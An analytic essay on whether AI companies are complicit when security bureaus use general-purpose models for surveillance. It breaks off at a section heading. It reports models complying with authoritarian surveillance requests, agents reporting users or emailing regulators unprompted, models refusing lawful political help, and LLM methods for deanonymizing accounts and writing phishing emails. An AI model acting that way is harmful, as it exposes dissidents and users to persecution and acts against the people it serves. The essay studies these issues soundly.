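Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) grounds complicity in intentional participation. Its central rule, the Complicity Principle, is quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018). Under this rule, people are accountable for what others do if they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes. Kutz wanted to explain cases like the bombing of Dresden, where the city would have burned even if one of the hundreds of planes had not taken part. Each airman had a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do his part in something that a group does together. Two friends have the same kind of intention when one buys wine and the other buys cheese for their picnic.

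A company that sells a bureau an unmodified model doesn't seem to have an intention of this kind. It would be just as happy if the bureau paid for the subscription and never logged in. Kutz calls such help facilitation, which means aiding others in a wrong without intentionally promoting it. He discusses it apart from his main cases, in a chapter called *Problematic Accountability* that also covers pollution, and says there that the usual basis for his principle is missing. His account lends support to the tailoring test, because a firm does its part in the bureau's plan when it builds to the bureau's specification, but not when it sells the bureau the same product it sells everyone else.

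Two of Kutz's examples, which Pauer-Studer describes, blur this line. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as ordinary consumer products. Kutz holds that the engineer's constant dealings with the company are enough for complicity, even if the engineer dislikes the mines. In the other, Miriam, a pacifist, does Defense Department-funded research in a university lab on a technology that the military will probably use in weapons. Kutz rejects her excuse that she only works in the lab, because her work there makes sense only as part of the funder's larger project. The engineer's modules also have innocent uses, so supplying a general-purpose product doesn't rule out participation. Participation seems to depend on continuing work inside someone else's enterprise. A company that sells the bureau one license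 is outside that enterprise, but a company that gives the bureau an account manager, helps its analysts get better results and renews the contract every year is harder to classify.

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on psychology. People accused of complicity describe their own actions favorably, and some deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She asks instead whether they can coherently describe their work as harmless, given the practices of the organization they serve. Her account is about people inside organizations, such as the SS judge Konrad Morgen, but a similar standard could apply to suppliers. A model company could not coherently describe its business with the bureau as selling a writing aid once its staff had read the bureau's requests for files on critics. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle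 from intentional to knowing participation. That would include more suppliers, if selling counts as participation at all.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that no one can be complicit without affecting what happens. He holds that principals and accomplices both change the world, and that accomplices do it "by making a difference to the difference that principals make." For example, someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but only the hitman kills. On this view, an attempt to help that has no effect on the wrongdoer may be wrong in itself, but it isn't complicity.

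Tailoring has no special place in Gardner's account. If the bureau's analysts never open the program a contractor wrote for them, the contractor is not an accomplice, however well the program fits their needs. If they use an unmodified model to write files that lead to arrests, the model's supplier has contributed to the arrests. Gardner leaves open what the supplier must know or intend, so this contribution alone doesn't make the supplier complicit, but he gives no reason to think that a general product can't count as help.

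Gardner also thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice. He limits this because people can usually prevent their own wrongs more easily than other people's, so they often do better to focus on their own conduct. That is a reason not to treat most sellers as accomplices, but a weak one when a company runs the bureau's model on its own computers and could close the account immediately.

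Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set a minimum standard for complicity based on contribution and knowledge. The contributor must act voluntarily and must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that it is contributing and that the other party is doing wrong. It need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in the wrongdoing. Lepora and Goodin criticize Kutz for conflating participating, which people do from inside a group, with contributing, which outsiders can do. For example, someone who gives money at the door for a Scout troop's project has contributed to the project without joining the troop.

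By this standard, a company that knows what the bureau is doing with its unmodified model is complicit. Tailoring matters when Lepora and Goodin grade how deeply a contributor is involved. They ask whether the contributor helped to make the plan or merely followed it, how closely it tracked what the wrongdoer was doing, and how near its contribution was to the wrong. A supplier that tailors its product is usually more deeply involved by at least some of these criteria and can hardly claim ignorance, but none of the criteria requires tailoring.

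Lepora and Goodin's account gives the most plausible results for the search program. Under it, both the contractor and the news-software company are blameworthy, the contractor can be more blameworthy, and the contractor is excused if the bureau tricked it. Kutz's principle does not easily cover the news-software company, and Gardner's account needs the condition about knowledge that he leaves aside. If Lepora and Goodin are right, tailoring matters mostly as evidence, though it can also make a knowing supplier more blameworthy. The main worry about their account is that it makes so many other people complicit.

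### The case for keeping the test

Hajdin describes Gardner's principle that if A contributes to B and B contributes to C, then A contributes to C. Even a mine that sells coal to the bureau's power company therefore contributes to the arrests. Requiring knowledge doesn't exclude all such suppliers, because everyone in the capital may know what goes on in the bureau's building.

Criminal law shows how far liability for minor help can extend. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, lists court decisions under which someone is guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while the thief empties a cash register, or of making illegal liquor for bringing the distiller lunch. He also cites a report on public attitudes in England, in which nearly 80% of people thought murder charges inappropriate for those who only help or encourage others to kill. Kaiserman would make responsibility proportional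 to the degree of causal contribution. A defender of the tailoring test could reply that the power company would then bear a little responsibility for every arrest, when it ought to bear none. Under the tailoring test, neither the power company nor the maker of the bureau's spreadsheets bears any responsibility.

The test also gives outsiders a way to check intent. Pauer-Studer objected to relying on intentions because the accused get to describe their own, but they would find it much harder to give an innocent description of a feature that picks out members of a banned religion. A company's knowledge can be difficult to establish, since it may be scattered among salespeople, engineers and monitoring staff who rarely talk to each other.

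A firm can also apply the test before a sale, when nobody can yet say how much the product will contribute to persecution. Its contribution depends on how the customer uses it, what else the customer could buy and at what price.

Rules based on knowledge may also reduce privacy. If companies have to find out what their customers are doing, they have to read what customers write, so journalists and lawyers who use the same model as the bureau would lose privacy too. A ban on building tools for persecution would not require this monitoring.

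These are good reasons for a rule against tailoring, but weaker reasons for having no other rule. A speed limit is clear and easy to apply, but a driver who obeys it can still drive dangerously. Defenders who want the tailoring test to excuse every supplier of an unmodified product need to show that any wider rule would make the power company complicit.

### Separating a model from a spreadsheet

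Critics of the test can reply that a model differs from electricity or a spreadsheet in how much it contributes, what its supplier knows and how much control the supplier keeps. None of these differences is enough by itself.

Suppliers differ in how much they can know about the use of their products. The power company knows who its customer is, but not what any particular computer in the building is doing. A firm whose spreadsheet program runs on the bureau's own machines knows even less. The supplier of a hosted model can know that an analyst asked which of 40 people had organized a march. It would then know about the wrongful use itself, not just the customer's bad reputation. But a company that hosts spreadsheets online could find out similar things, so knowledge doesn't always distinguish a hosted model from a spreadsheet program.

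The size of a contribution is a poor measure of complicity. The bureau would produce almost nothing without electricity, so by that measure the power company would be more complicit than the supplier of any model. A better measure is how much of the wrongful work the product does. Lepora and Goodin's idea of proximity is useful here because it depends on how many choices and chances remain between a contribution and the wrong. An analyst using a spreadsheet has to decide who the organizers are and type in their names, whereas a model can make that judgment and give the analyst a name. The analyst may check it, and the police still have to decide on an arrest, but the model has done part of the selecting.

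The power company also has some control, since it could stop serving the bureau, but that would turn off the lights for the prisoners in the cells and the officers who investigate burglaries. A hosted model's supplier can close one account or refuse one kind of request. Hajdin proposes that courts weigh the harm of a business's help against its social value. This supports treating the two cases differently, because supplying a building with power does a lot of good unrelated to persecution.

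The three factors work much better together. A supplier of an unmodified product could be complicit if it knows about the wrongful use, the product does a substantial part of the wrongful work, and the supplier could stop helping without much harm to others but doesn't. The power company doesn't meet the last two conditions. The maker of the installed spreadsheet doesn't know about the use and can't stop it. The supplier of a hosted model meets all three if it has read the bureau's requests and keeps the account open.

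A company that hosts spreadsheets might sometimes meet them too. If it discovers that the bureau is using a shared sheet to choose whom to detain, and keeps the customer anyway, calling it complicit doesn't seem absurd. The comparison with spreadsheets sounds damaging mainly because people imagine a seller who knows nothing and can do nothing.

The defenders of the test are right that this rule is less precise than theirs. "Substantial" and "without much harm" are matters of judgment, and a company can't settle them before a sale. But a company that hosts its model doesn't have to, because it can sell the subscription and decide again when it learns how the bureau is using the model.

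How much the company must check is a harder question. Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they "could and should have known," meaning what they could have found out and should have taken the time and effort to find out. This standard presumably requires more checking of a security bureau's account than of a student's. It doesn't obviously require reading everyone's messages, but it leaves the limit vague, and the privacy worry remains.

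### Uplift and decisiveness in an invented example

In the following invented example, a bureau compiles dossiers on critics and uses one system at a time.

| How the bureau works | Dossiers per month | Uplift over unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 100 | None |
| With a purpose-built tool | 200 | 100 |
| With the best substitute model | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| With the general model | 2,000 | 1,900 |

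The general model's uplift is 19 times that of the purpose-built tool. Its marginal contribution is only 200 dossiers a month, but that is still twice the purpose-built tool's entire uplift.

Whether the general model is decisive depends on how one describes the wrong. If the wrong is the whole campaign against critics, the model isn't decisive, since the campaign would continue at nine-tenths of its present size without it. If each dossier is a separate wrong, the model is decisive for 200 of them. Assuming the bureau works from its most important critics to its least important, these are the dossiers on the 200 least important.

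Facts outside the table can also change the answer. Suppose the bureau wants to arrest a network of 1,900 people in one night, before they can warn each other, and needs dossiers on all of them within a month. The substitute can't produce that many in time, so the whole operation depends on the general model. Or suppose the prisons have room for only 500 more people. Then the extra 200 dossiers may not lead to any extra arrests.

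The effect of closing the account also depends on how long the bureau takes to replace the general model. If it needed three months to set up the substitute and worked unaided until then, it would make 300 dossiers in those months instead of 6,000. The company would therefore prevent 5,700 dossiers by closing the account, and another 200 each month after that.

The company also can't be sure that the substitute will be available, since that supplier may refuse to serve the bureau too. Say there is a 30% chance of this, in which case the bureau would go back to the purpose-built tool and lose 1,800 dossiers a month instead of 200. The general model's expected marginal contribution is then:

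(0.7 × 200) + (0.3 × 1,800) = 680 dossiers a month

Centrality, a related measure from Lepora and Goodin, is the share of the possible ways a wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. For the first 200 people on the bureau's list, the general model's centrality is zero, because the purpose-built tool would reach them anyway. For the next 1,600 it is 0.3, and for the last 200 it is 1. Adding these values for everyone on the list gives 680 again. Because centrality is a matter of degree, it avoids a sharp line between decisive contributions and all others. It also depends on what the supplier could reasonably expect when it acted, so learning later that a rival was willing doesn't make the supplier innocent.

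### "Someone else would have supplied it"

In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point," because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument. The model company could similarly argue that 1,800 of the bureau's 2,000 dossiers would exist without its help.

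At best, that excuses the company for 1,800 dossiers but not for the other 200. Christensen points out that a customer usually has a reason for choosing one weapons supplier over another, such as price or quality, so a seller should presume that its sale makes a difference. The same applies to a company whose general model a bureau pays for when it could use the substitute.

The factual claim that another supplier would step in is also difficult to establish. According to Christensen, an arms seller would have to know how much its rivals can supply, when, at what price and whether their governments might revoke the licenses. By competing, the seller may also lower prices and so let the customer buy more. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) similarly argues that countries that lose access to American arms weigh many factors before turning to another supplier,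 so they will not necessarily switch quickly.

Sellers sometimes don't know how much they are supplying. In 2015 Britain issued a license for unlimited sales of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong. Christensen argues that a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed to be sold can't claim to know that the sales made no difference. A model company that doesn't track how the bureau uses its product is in much the same position.

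Even if the company has done its research and is right about the 1,800, Gardner would reject the excuse. He agrees that an arms dealer's sale may displace a rival's, but he denies that the two cancel out. The dealer has to answer for his own deals, and he can justify them by pointing to his rivals' deals only if he acted to prevent those deals, not if he was simply after the money.

Christensen discusses a case by the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveler jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it seems clearly wrong for the traveler to accept. The case differs from a supplier's because, as Christensen notes, the traveler would intend the harm, while many arms exporters merely foresee it and would be satisfied if the weapons were never used. Still, it shows that "it would have happened anyway" isn't a general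 excuse for taking part.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, may object that the company's refusal to take part does nothing for the 1,800 people whose dossiers the substitute would write. Christensen tries to answer them on their own terms, arguing that victims can suffer from the insult of learning that a seller disregarded their interests, and that each new seller adds an insult even if it adds no weapons. That seems true, but the harm depends on what the victims find out, and it is small compared with prison.

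Consequentialists are right that the marginal contribution measures how much the company would help the bureau's targets by closing the account, which in the example means 200 fewer dossiers a month. What the company has to answer for while the account stays open is a separate question, and the answer depends on the 2,000 dossiers its model is helping to write.

British politicians have defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia with a more respectable version of the excuse, which holds that such sales can be permissible or even laudable. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* develops and evaluates this argument. An AI company might likewise say that its model refuses the bureau's worst requests and the substitute doesn't. If those refusals held the bureau to 1,500 dossiers a month instead of 1,800, serving it would spare 300 people a month. This defence would meet Gardner's condition if the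 company kept the account for that reason. But the company's model would have to actually reduce the number of dossiers, and in the original example the general model produces more than the substitute.

Requiring a decisive contribution works especially badly when several suppliers could each do the whole job. Suppose three companies sell models that can each produce 2,000 dossiers a month. Each company's marginal contribution is zero, so none of them could be complicit under this requirement, and each could become blameless just because the others were willing to do the same thing. Lepora and Goodin compare a firing squad in which four bullets reach the victim's heart at the same moment. No marksman made the difference, but each shot was potentially essential, since the other guns might have jammed. Katz, writing about people who buy from companies that do wrong, also argues that a purchase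 can causally contribute to an outcome even when far more people contribute than the outcome requires.

What each supplier contributes depends on how the bureau uses the three models. If it divides the list among them, each model helps produce its own share. If it runs every name through all of them to check the results, the suppliers are like the marksmen. If it uses only one company's model and never approaches the others, the other companies have contributed nothing, although they would have been willing.

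The accounts disagree about a model that the bureau pays for as a backup and never uses. For Gardner, the supplier hasn't helped unless having the backup encouraged the bureau. For Lepora and Goodin, the supplier has made a potentially essential contribution. In *Causeless complicity*, a reply to Gardner, Kutz (2007) also argues that a potential cause can be enough. He discusses Tally, an Alabama judge whose brothers-in-law set out to kill a man in the 1890s. Tally told a telegraph operator not to deliver a warning to the victim. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved the man, but the court held that depriving him of "a single chance of life" was enough. However, Kutz thinks that the accomplice's state of mind unites cases of complicity, and Tally wanted the killing to succeed. A company that sells a backup subscription for the money has no such aim.

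There is less dispute about cases in which the bureau does use the model. Kutz, Gardner, and Lepora and Goodin disagree about much else, but none of them requires a contribution to be decisive. Step 4 of the objection can therefore refer to large, knowing contributions instead of decisive ones.

### Models that tailor on request

Defenders of the tailoring test can also respond that it already covers hosted models. Suppose the bureau asks a hosted model for a program that collects posts, matches their authors to phone numbers and ranks them by influence, much as the consultant in Mali had Claude write phone-surveillance software. The model writes the program on the supplier's computers, for one customer and one purpose. If the supplier's own programmers had done this, everyone would call it tailoring, even if they had never told their managers. On this view, the supplier has adapted its product,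 so it is complicit under the test, and the test isn't under-inclusive.

This argument has some force, because the company sells a product that does a programmer's work and collects the fee. It would be odd if a firm could escape responsibility for a kind of work just by automating it. But human programmers who write a tracking program usually understand what it is for, and that understanding is a large part of why people blame the firm. When a model writes the program, perhaps nobody at the company knows it exists.

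A self-service key-cutting machine raises the same problem. A burglar who has borrowed a key can use the machine to make a copy that fits exactly one lock. The copy is perfectly tailored to the burglary, but the machine's owner, who is absent and unaware of it, isn't complicit. If the owner later sees on the security video that the same burglar copies keys every week, and still leaves the machine on, the owner may well be complicit, even though the keys are no more tailored than before.

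Unlike a key-cutting machine, a model processes the bureau's description of what the program is for, and the supplier could train it to refuse such requests or report them. That affects what the supplier should have known, but it doesn't mean that any person knew.

The defense also makes the test too broad. If a program that a model writes on request counts as tailored, then so, it seems, does a dossier in the bureau's own format or a summary that answers one analyst's question, because almost everything a model writes fits a particular request. Suppliers of hosted models would then be complicit in every wrong that any subscriber committed using the models, including wrongs the suppliers had no way to discover. Defenders of the test could limit it to adaptation that the supplier knows about. That gives more sensible results, but it makes the supplier's knowledge the deciding factor, which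 is roughly what the critics wanted.

The most reasonable position is probably that automated adaptation counts against a supplier once someone there learns of it, or would have learned of it through checks the supplier ought to have made. Under this standard, a supplier couldn't protect itself by turning off monitoring for government accounts, but one well-disguised request among millions wouldn't make it complicit.

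Open-weight models make the on-demand defense harder to maintain. A bureau can download one and have it write the same surveillance program on the bureau's own machines. Since the model and the program may be identical in both cases, it would be strange to say that the supplier tailored the program only when the model ran in the supplier's data center. The computer's location does matter, because it affects what the supplier can find out and stop. This is another sign that a hosted supplier's complicity comes from its knowledge and control, not from tailoring.

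The supplier of an open-weight model has to answer for releasing it. At the time of release, it usually knows only that some security services will probably misuse the model and that a great many others will use it well. That puts it closer to the face-recognition researcher in Reagle's example than to a company with a security bureau among its customers. Hajdin describes a broader basis for complicity, which is raising the risk of a crime. In 2017 a Dutch appeals court convicted Guus Kouwenhoven, a timber executive who had supplied weapons to Charles Taylor's forces in Liberia, although the causal link between the weapons and the crimes was not established. But Kouwenhoven supplied a particular armed force that was likely to commit atrocities, whereas a company that releases an open-weight model supplies it to everyone.

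On the other hand, a company cannot take back the release of an open-weight model, and Lepora and Goodin think that an irreversible act can have an especially strong influence on a wrong, even from a distance. Suppose that the substitute in the example, which produces 1,800 dossiers a month, is the first open-weight model of its kind. Before its release, the bureau's fallback was the purpose-built tool, which produced 200. The release permanently raises the fallback by 1,600 dossiers a month, whatever the company with the hosted model later decides. It also reduces the hosted model's marginal contribution from 1,800 to 200, which makes it easier for that company to say that someone else would have supplied the bureau. A second open-weight model of the same quality would add nothing to the bureau's capacity unless the first somehow became unavailable. The company that releases the first model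 therefore has more to justify than the company that releases the second, even though neither has tailored anything.

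## Controlled tests of what unmodified models can do

Step 2 of the objection is that unadapted general-purpose models can do the analytic work of repression. Researchers have tested this by checking whether models can work out who wrote a post or where a photograph was taken. The results support step 2 fairly strongly for material that people have put online in English, but are much less informative about the files that a security bureau keeps.

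In the main experiments on naming people and locating photographs, the researchers did not fine-tune a model for the task. This matters because a result that depended on fine-tuning would be little evidence of what an off-the-shelf product can do, whereas anyone with a subscription can prompt a model, meaning write instructions and supply material.

### Inferring traits from posts

Privacy research on language models used to focus on whether they would repeat personal details from their training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that pretrained models could also infer facts about an author from new text, on a scale that had not been possible before. Neither the models' safety training nor anonymizing the text was an effective defense. Deleting a city's name from a post, for example, can leave in a local nickname for its trams that still identifies the city.

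Du and colleagues later built AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that together collect sensitive traits from pseudonymous accounts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy was 85–92%. The paper also describes an experiment in which agents used public sources to build profiles of particular people, and 88% of the profiles were comprehensive. The agents then used the profiles to write deceptive emails, and people clicked on the links about as often as those in emails written by human experts.

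These scores are high, but errors accumulate in a dossier. If a file lists five traits and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole file is right only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Researchers can also score only traits that have a known answer, such as a person's city or job. A bureau would often rather know who is organizing the others, but nobody has confirmed answers to score those guesses against.

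### Linking accounts to names

Pseudonyms used to give most people reasonable protection, because unmasking an account took a skilled investigator hours. To test whether a model could unmask accounts, Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarize each user's posts and remove names, handles and other direct identifiers. Then they gave the summary to an AI agent with web search and prompted it to identify the user.

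The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours to do what the agent did in minutes, but they did not test human investigators.

The researchers acknowledge that their targets were easier than most. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, and probably reveal more in their posts than a careful dissident would. A smaller experiment used 33 scientists whose names really had been withheld, in interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They checked the names by hand, with no answer key, so the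 true figure is uncertain.

Lermen and colleagues also ran larger experiments in which the models had to match each profile to one of thousands of candidates. They compared the models with an older technique that other researchers had devised to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The table gives each method's recall at 99% precision. Recall is the share of findable people that a method correctly identifies, and 99% precision means that 99 of every 100 matches it reports are right.

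| Matching task | Candidates | Older technique | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| The same Reddit users in different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| The same Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | Near 0% | About a third |

In the film forum test, where the score was low, the models had only film reviews to work with, and about half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for users with ten or more. Government critics who post often are presumably much easier to find than those who rarely post.

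Memorizing the forums during training could explain only part of the models' high scores, because the same model found more people when the researchers had it reason for longer. On the LinkedIn task, longer reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%.

The suppliers of these models, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, adapted nothing for the experiments. The researchers wrote instructions for each stage and software to pass material from one model to the next. This is tailoring by the user, and a bureau's own programmers could do it. The older technique isn't a modern surveillance product, so its poor results support step 2 but not step 3, which compares general models with purpose-built tools.

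### Locating photographs

There is less evidence on photographs, and it is older. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on single Google Street View images from around the world. Many of the models had a median error of less than 300 km, although they had not been trained specifically for the task.

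An error of 300 km is too large for finding a house, but it may be small enough to suggest which country an exile has fled to, and a bureau could combine the location with other clues. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so the result is better read as a minimum for what they can do than as a current estimate.

Street View images show roads, signs and buildings, but a dissident may post a picture of a kitchen. A later benchmark, *Where on Earth* (2025), has a similar limitation. It uses only public material that explicitly reveals the location, and it excludes anything with personally identifying information. Those were responsible choices, but they mean a model's score doesn't measure how well it could find someone who is trying to stay hidden.

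### From test data to a bureau's files

A real bureau's material would be much messier and might include scanned interrogation notes, three spellings of one surname, phone logs with missing dates and informants' reports that contradict each other. Models that do well on forum posts can do badly on other documents. In work that Lermen and colleagues cite, models often identified people from Wikipedia text, but even the best struggled with anonymized court decisions.

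The results also may not carry over to other languages, because Hacker News and the Reddit film forums are mostly in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 acknowledges that the quality of the model's output varies by language. A bureau that monitors a minority may need a model to understand jokes and slang in a language with little written material online.

A state also has records the researchers lacked. It may hold phone registrations, border crossings and identity photographs, and it can order a website to reveal who owns an account. With these records, a model could probably identify more people than it did in the experiments, but the state would also need the model less. If a phone company will hand over a subscriber's name on request, the model is almost no help in finding that name, and its main use would be deciding whose name to request.

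None of the experiments covered the whole process from analysis to arrest. Staff still have to read the profile, believe it, find the person and decide what to do. The experiments therefore give good evidence of capability and some evidence of low cost, but they don't measure how much the models would increase repression.

### False matches when few people are wanted

Most people whom a state monitors are of no interest to it, and this makes even an accurate system produce mostly false matches. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to people the state is looking for. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts accounts into "flag" and "ignore," finds 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

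true matches = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false matches = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of flagged accounts that are correct = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier labels 99% of the accounts correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong, so almost everyone a court convicted on this evidence would be innocent.

A bureau can still use the classifier as a filter. It shortens the list from 1,000,000 accounts to 10,089 and loses only ten of the wanted people. A second check can shorten it further. The figures in the table hold if this check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it.

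| Stage | Wanted people | Other people | Share wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After two checks | 81 | About 100 | About 45% |

Assuming independence is optimistic, since a model that misreads a sarcastic post once will probably misread it again. But a bureau could make the second check quite different from the first, for example by using phone records. It could also afford a closer look at everyone on the shorter list. Running Lermen and colleagues' agent on 10,089 accounts would cost about $10,000 to $40,000 at the $1 to $4 per profile they paid, compared with $1 million to $4 million for all the accounts.

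A repressive state may not bother with a second check, because it faces few consequences for its mistakes. The people it wrongly questions can't easily sue, and newspapers may not dare to report their cases. The first response to a flag might also be something milder than prison, such as sending an officer to visit, calling an employer or refusing a passport, which the bureau can do on weak evidence. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) cites reports that Chinese authorities have sometimes acted on uncertain, probabilistic results from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that checks people's behavior for supposed signs of instability.

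Fear can make an inaccurate system effective too. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) warns that large-scale automated enforcement would have "profound chilling effects," with people holding back for fear of being watched. In the example, an ordinary user has a 1% chance of being flagged and a wanted critic has a 90% chance, so everyone has a strong reason not to sound like a critic, even though nearly all the people flagged are innocent. People would have less reason to keep quiet if flags were purely random, because silence would offer no protection.

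A bureau will tolerate only so much error. Thirty officers making ten visits a day each would need about five weeks to see everyone on the list of 10,089, and they would spend nearly all of that time on the wrong people. A bureau looking for one fugitive, or afraid of angering its own supporters, has good reason to want a more accurate system.

Lermen and colleagues estimated that a more cautious version of their method could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match among the candidates. For the 1,000,000 accounts, that would mean nine correct names and one wrong one.

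This estimate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a sample with no false alarms. The researchers measured false alarms on about 5,000 accounts that had no match, and at such a low base rate, even one would have put 90% precision out of reach. If the true rate were one in 5,000, a sample of that size would still contain no false alarms more than a third of the time. Across 1,000,000 accounts, that rate would produce about 200 wrong names alongside the nine right ones.

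Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much harm a supplier contributes to. If the bureau punishes everyone the classifier flags, the 9,999 people it flags wrongly are victims too. A less accurate model could then contribute to more wrongs than a more accurate one, so a supplier can't defend itself just by pointing out that its model makes mistakes.

### Which requests models refuse

A model that can profile dissidents is of little use to a bureau if it refuses to do so. Until recently, few researchers had tested whether models would refuse. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) introduced a set of politically harmful requests because, it argues, earlier safety tests concentrated on ordinary crime and included little on surveillance or human rights violations.

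*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, including mass surveillance and the targeting of critics. When the requests were direct, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. For example, GPT-5.4 declined to build a system to identify protest organizers by face recognition. DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that penalized people for joining unauthorized protests.

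The differences between models were much smaller when the work looked routine. All five complied somewhat more often when a request used euphemisms, and almost always when it was for a small change to existing software, even if the software was plainly meant for repression. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents. Other language models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human raters' scores.

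Hussain tested ChatGPT between March and May 2026, using the free website without logging in, and got a very different result. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%) of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. It helped with six of the seven requests about surveillance infrastructure, such as camera networks, but with only two of the seven for automated monitoring with little human review. Hussain checked every response by hand.

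This doesn't necessarily contradict Hall's finding that GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model its free website uses, so Hussain may have tested a different one. The requests also differed. Hall's scenarios were openly authoritarian, while some of Hussain's requests could have come from an engineer with an ordinary job, and Hussain did not intend them to represent typical use. The two tests suggest that refusal depends heavily on whether a request reveals a repressive purpose. Much of a bureau's work wouldn't reveal one, since librarians and marketing departments also summarize posts and match records. For this reason, Lermen and colleagues doubt that suppliers can block deanonymization.

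Refusals can also hinder the people under surveillance. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In their main experiment, the requests came from citizens seeking help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. Only the place names and the word for the government changed between settings. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the English requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

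The language of the request also mattered. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other places was much smaller. But the Chinese-developed models deflected more of the political requests, for instance by directing the user to official channels. They deflected 23% of these requests in Chinese and 2% in English, a difference that a test counting only outright refusals would have missed.

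DeepSeek was one of the Chinese-developed models tested here, and an earlier version of it complied with most of the direct requests in Hall's experiment. The two sets of requests are too different for a precise comparison, but it seems a model can readily help a government score its citizens and also refuse to help those citizens write a petition.

*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would inform on the people using them. The researchers wrote 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, schools and police departments. In each, an agent worked through a folder of documents containing evidence of something reportable, from fraud to an employee's job search or political beliefs. Agents running on six of the ten models reported users in at least some cases without being explicitly told to. When the researchers rewrote the standing instructions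 an employer would give the agent, without retraining any model, almost all the models reported users in more than 75% of cases.

Some of those reports would be welcome, since the scenarios included serious safety failures as well as private matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes treated the monitoring of employees as the misconduct and emailed outside regulators about it. But the experiment shows that a user needs to do little tailoring to make a general-purpose assistant inform on people.

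Suppliers can change how often their models refuse, and some now train them on this kind of request. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic uses the Dictatorship Eval both to train and to evaluate Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored better on it than earlier versions. Training on a test makes the test less informative, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers can't see in advance.

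Newer models don't always refuse more. Anthropic tests its models on a set of conversations about tracking and surveillance, which it updated before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. It found that Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests about as well as the previous version overall but raised concerns earlier, for instance by asking what a tool was for before building it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. This matters particularly for state customers, because a security bureau can often say truthfully that its government has authorized the work.

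## Records of governments using general models for surveillance

Experiments can show what a model does when a researcher asks for help, but not whether security services ask for help or find the answers useful. Learning that requires access to their conversations with the model, which usually only the service and the supplier have. Nearly all the public evidence therefore comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned.

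The fullest record is the surveillance chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report on operations it disrupted between January and July. The users included Chinese police and state security offices, Iranian security units, a consultant to Mali's intelligence service and a company that sells surveillance software. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not the more powerful Fable and Mythos models, so a security agency could probably do more with the best model now on sale than these cases show.

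### How a supplier investigates its own users

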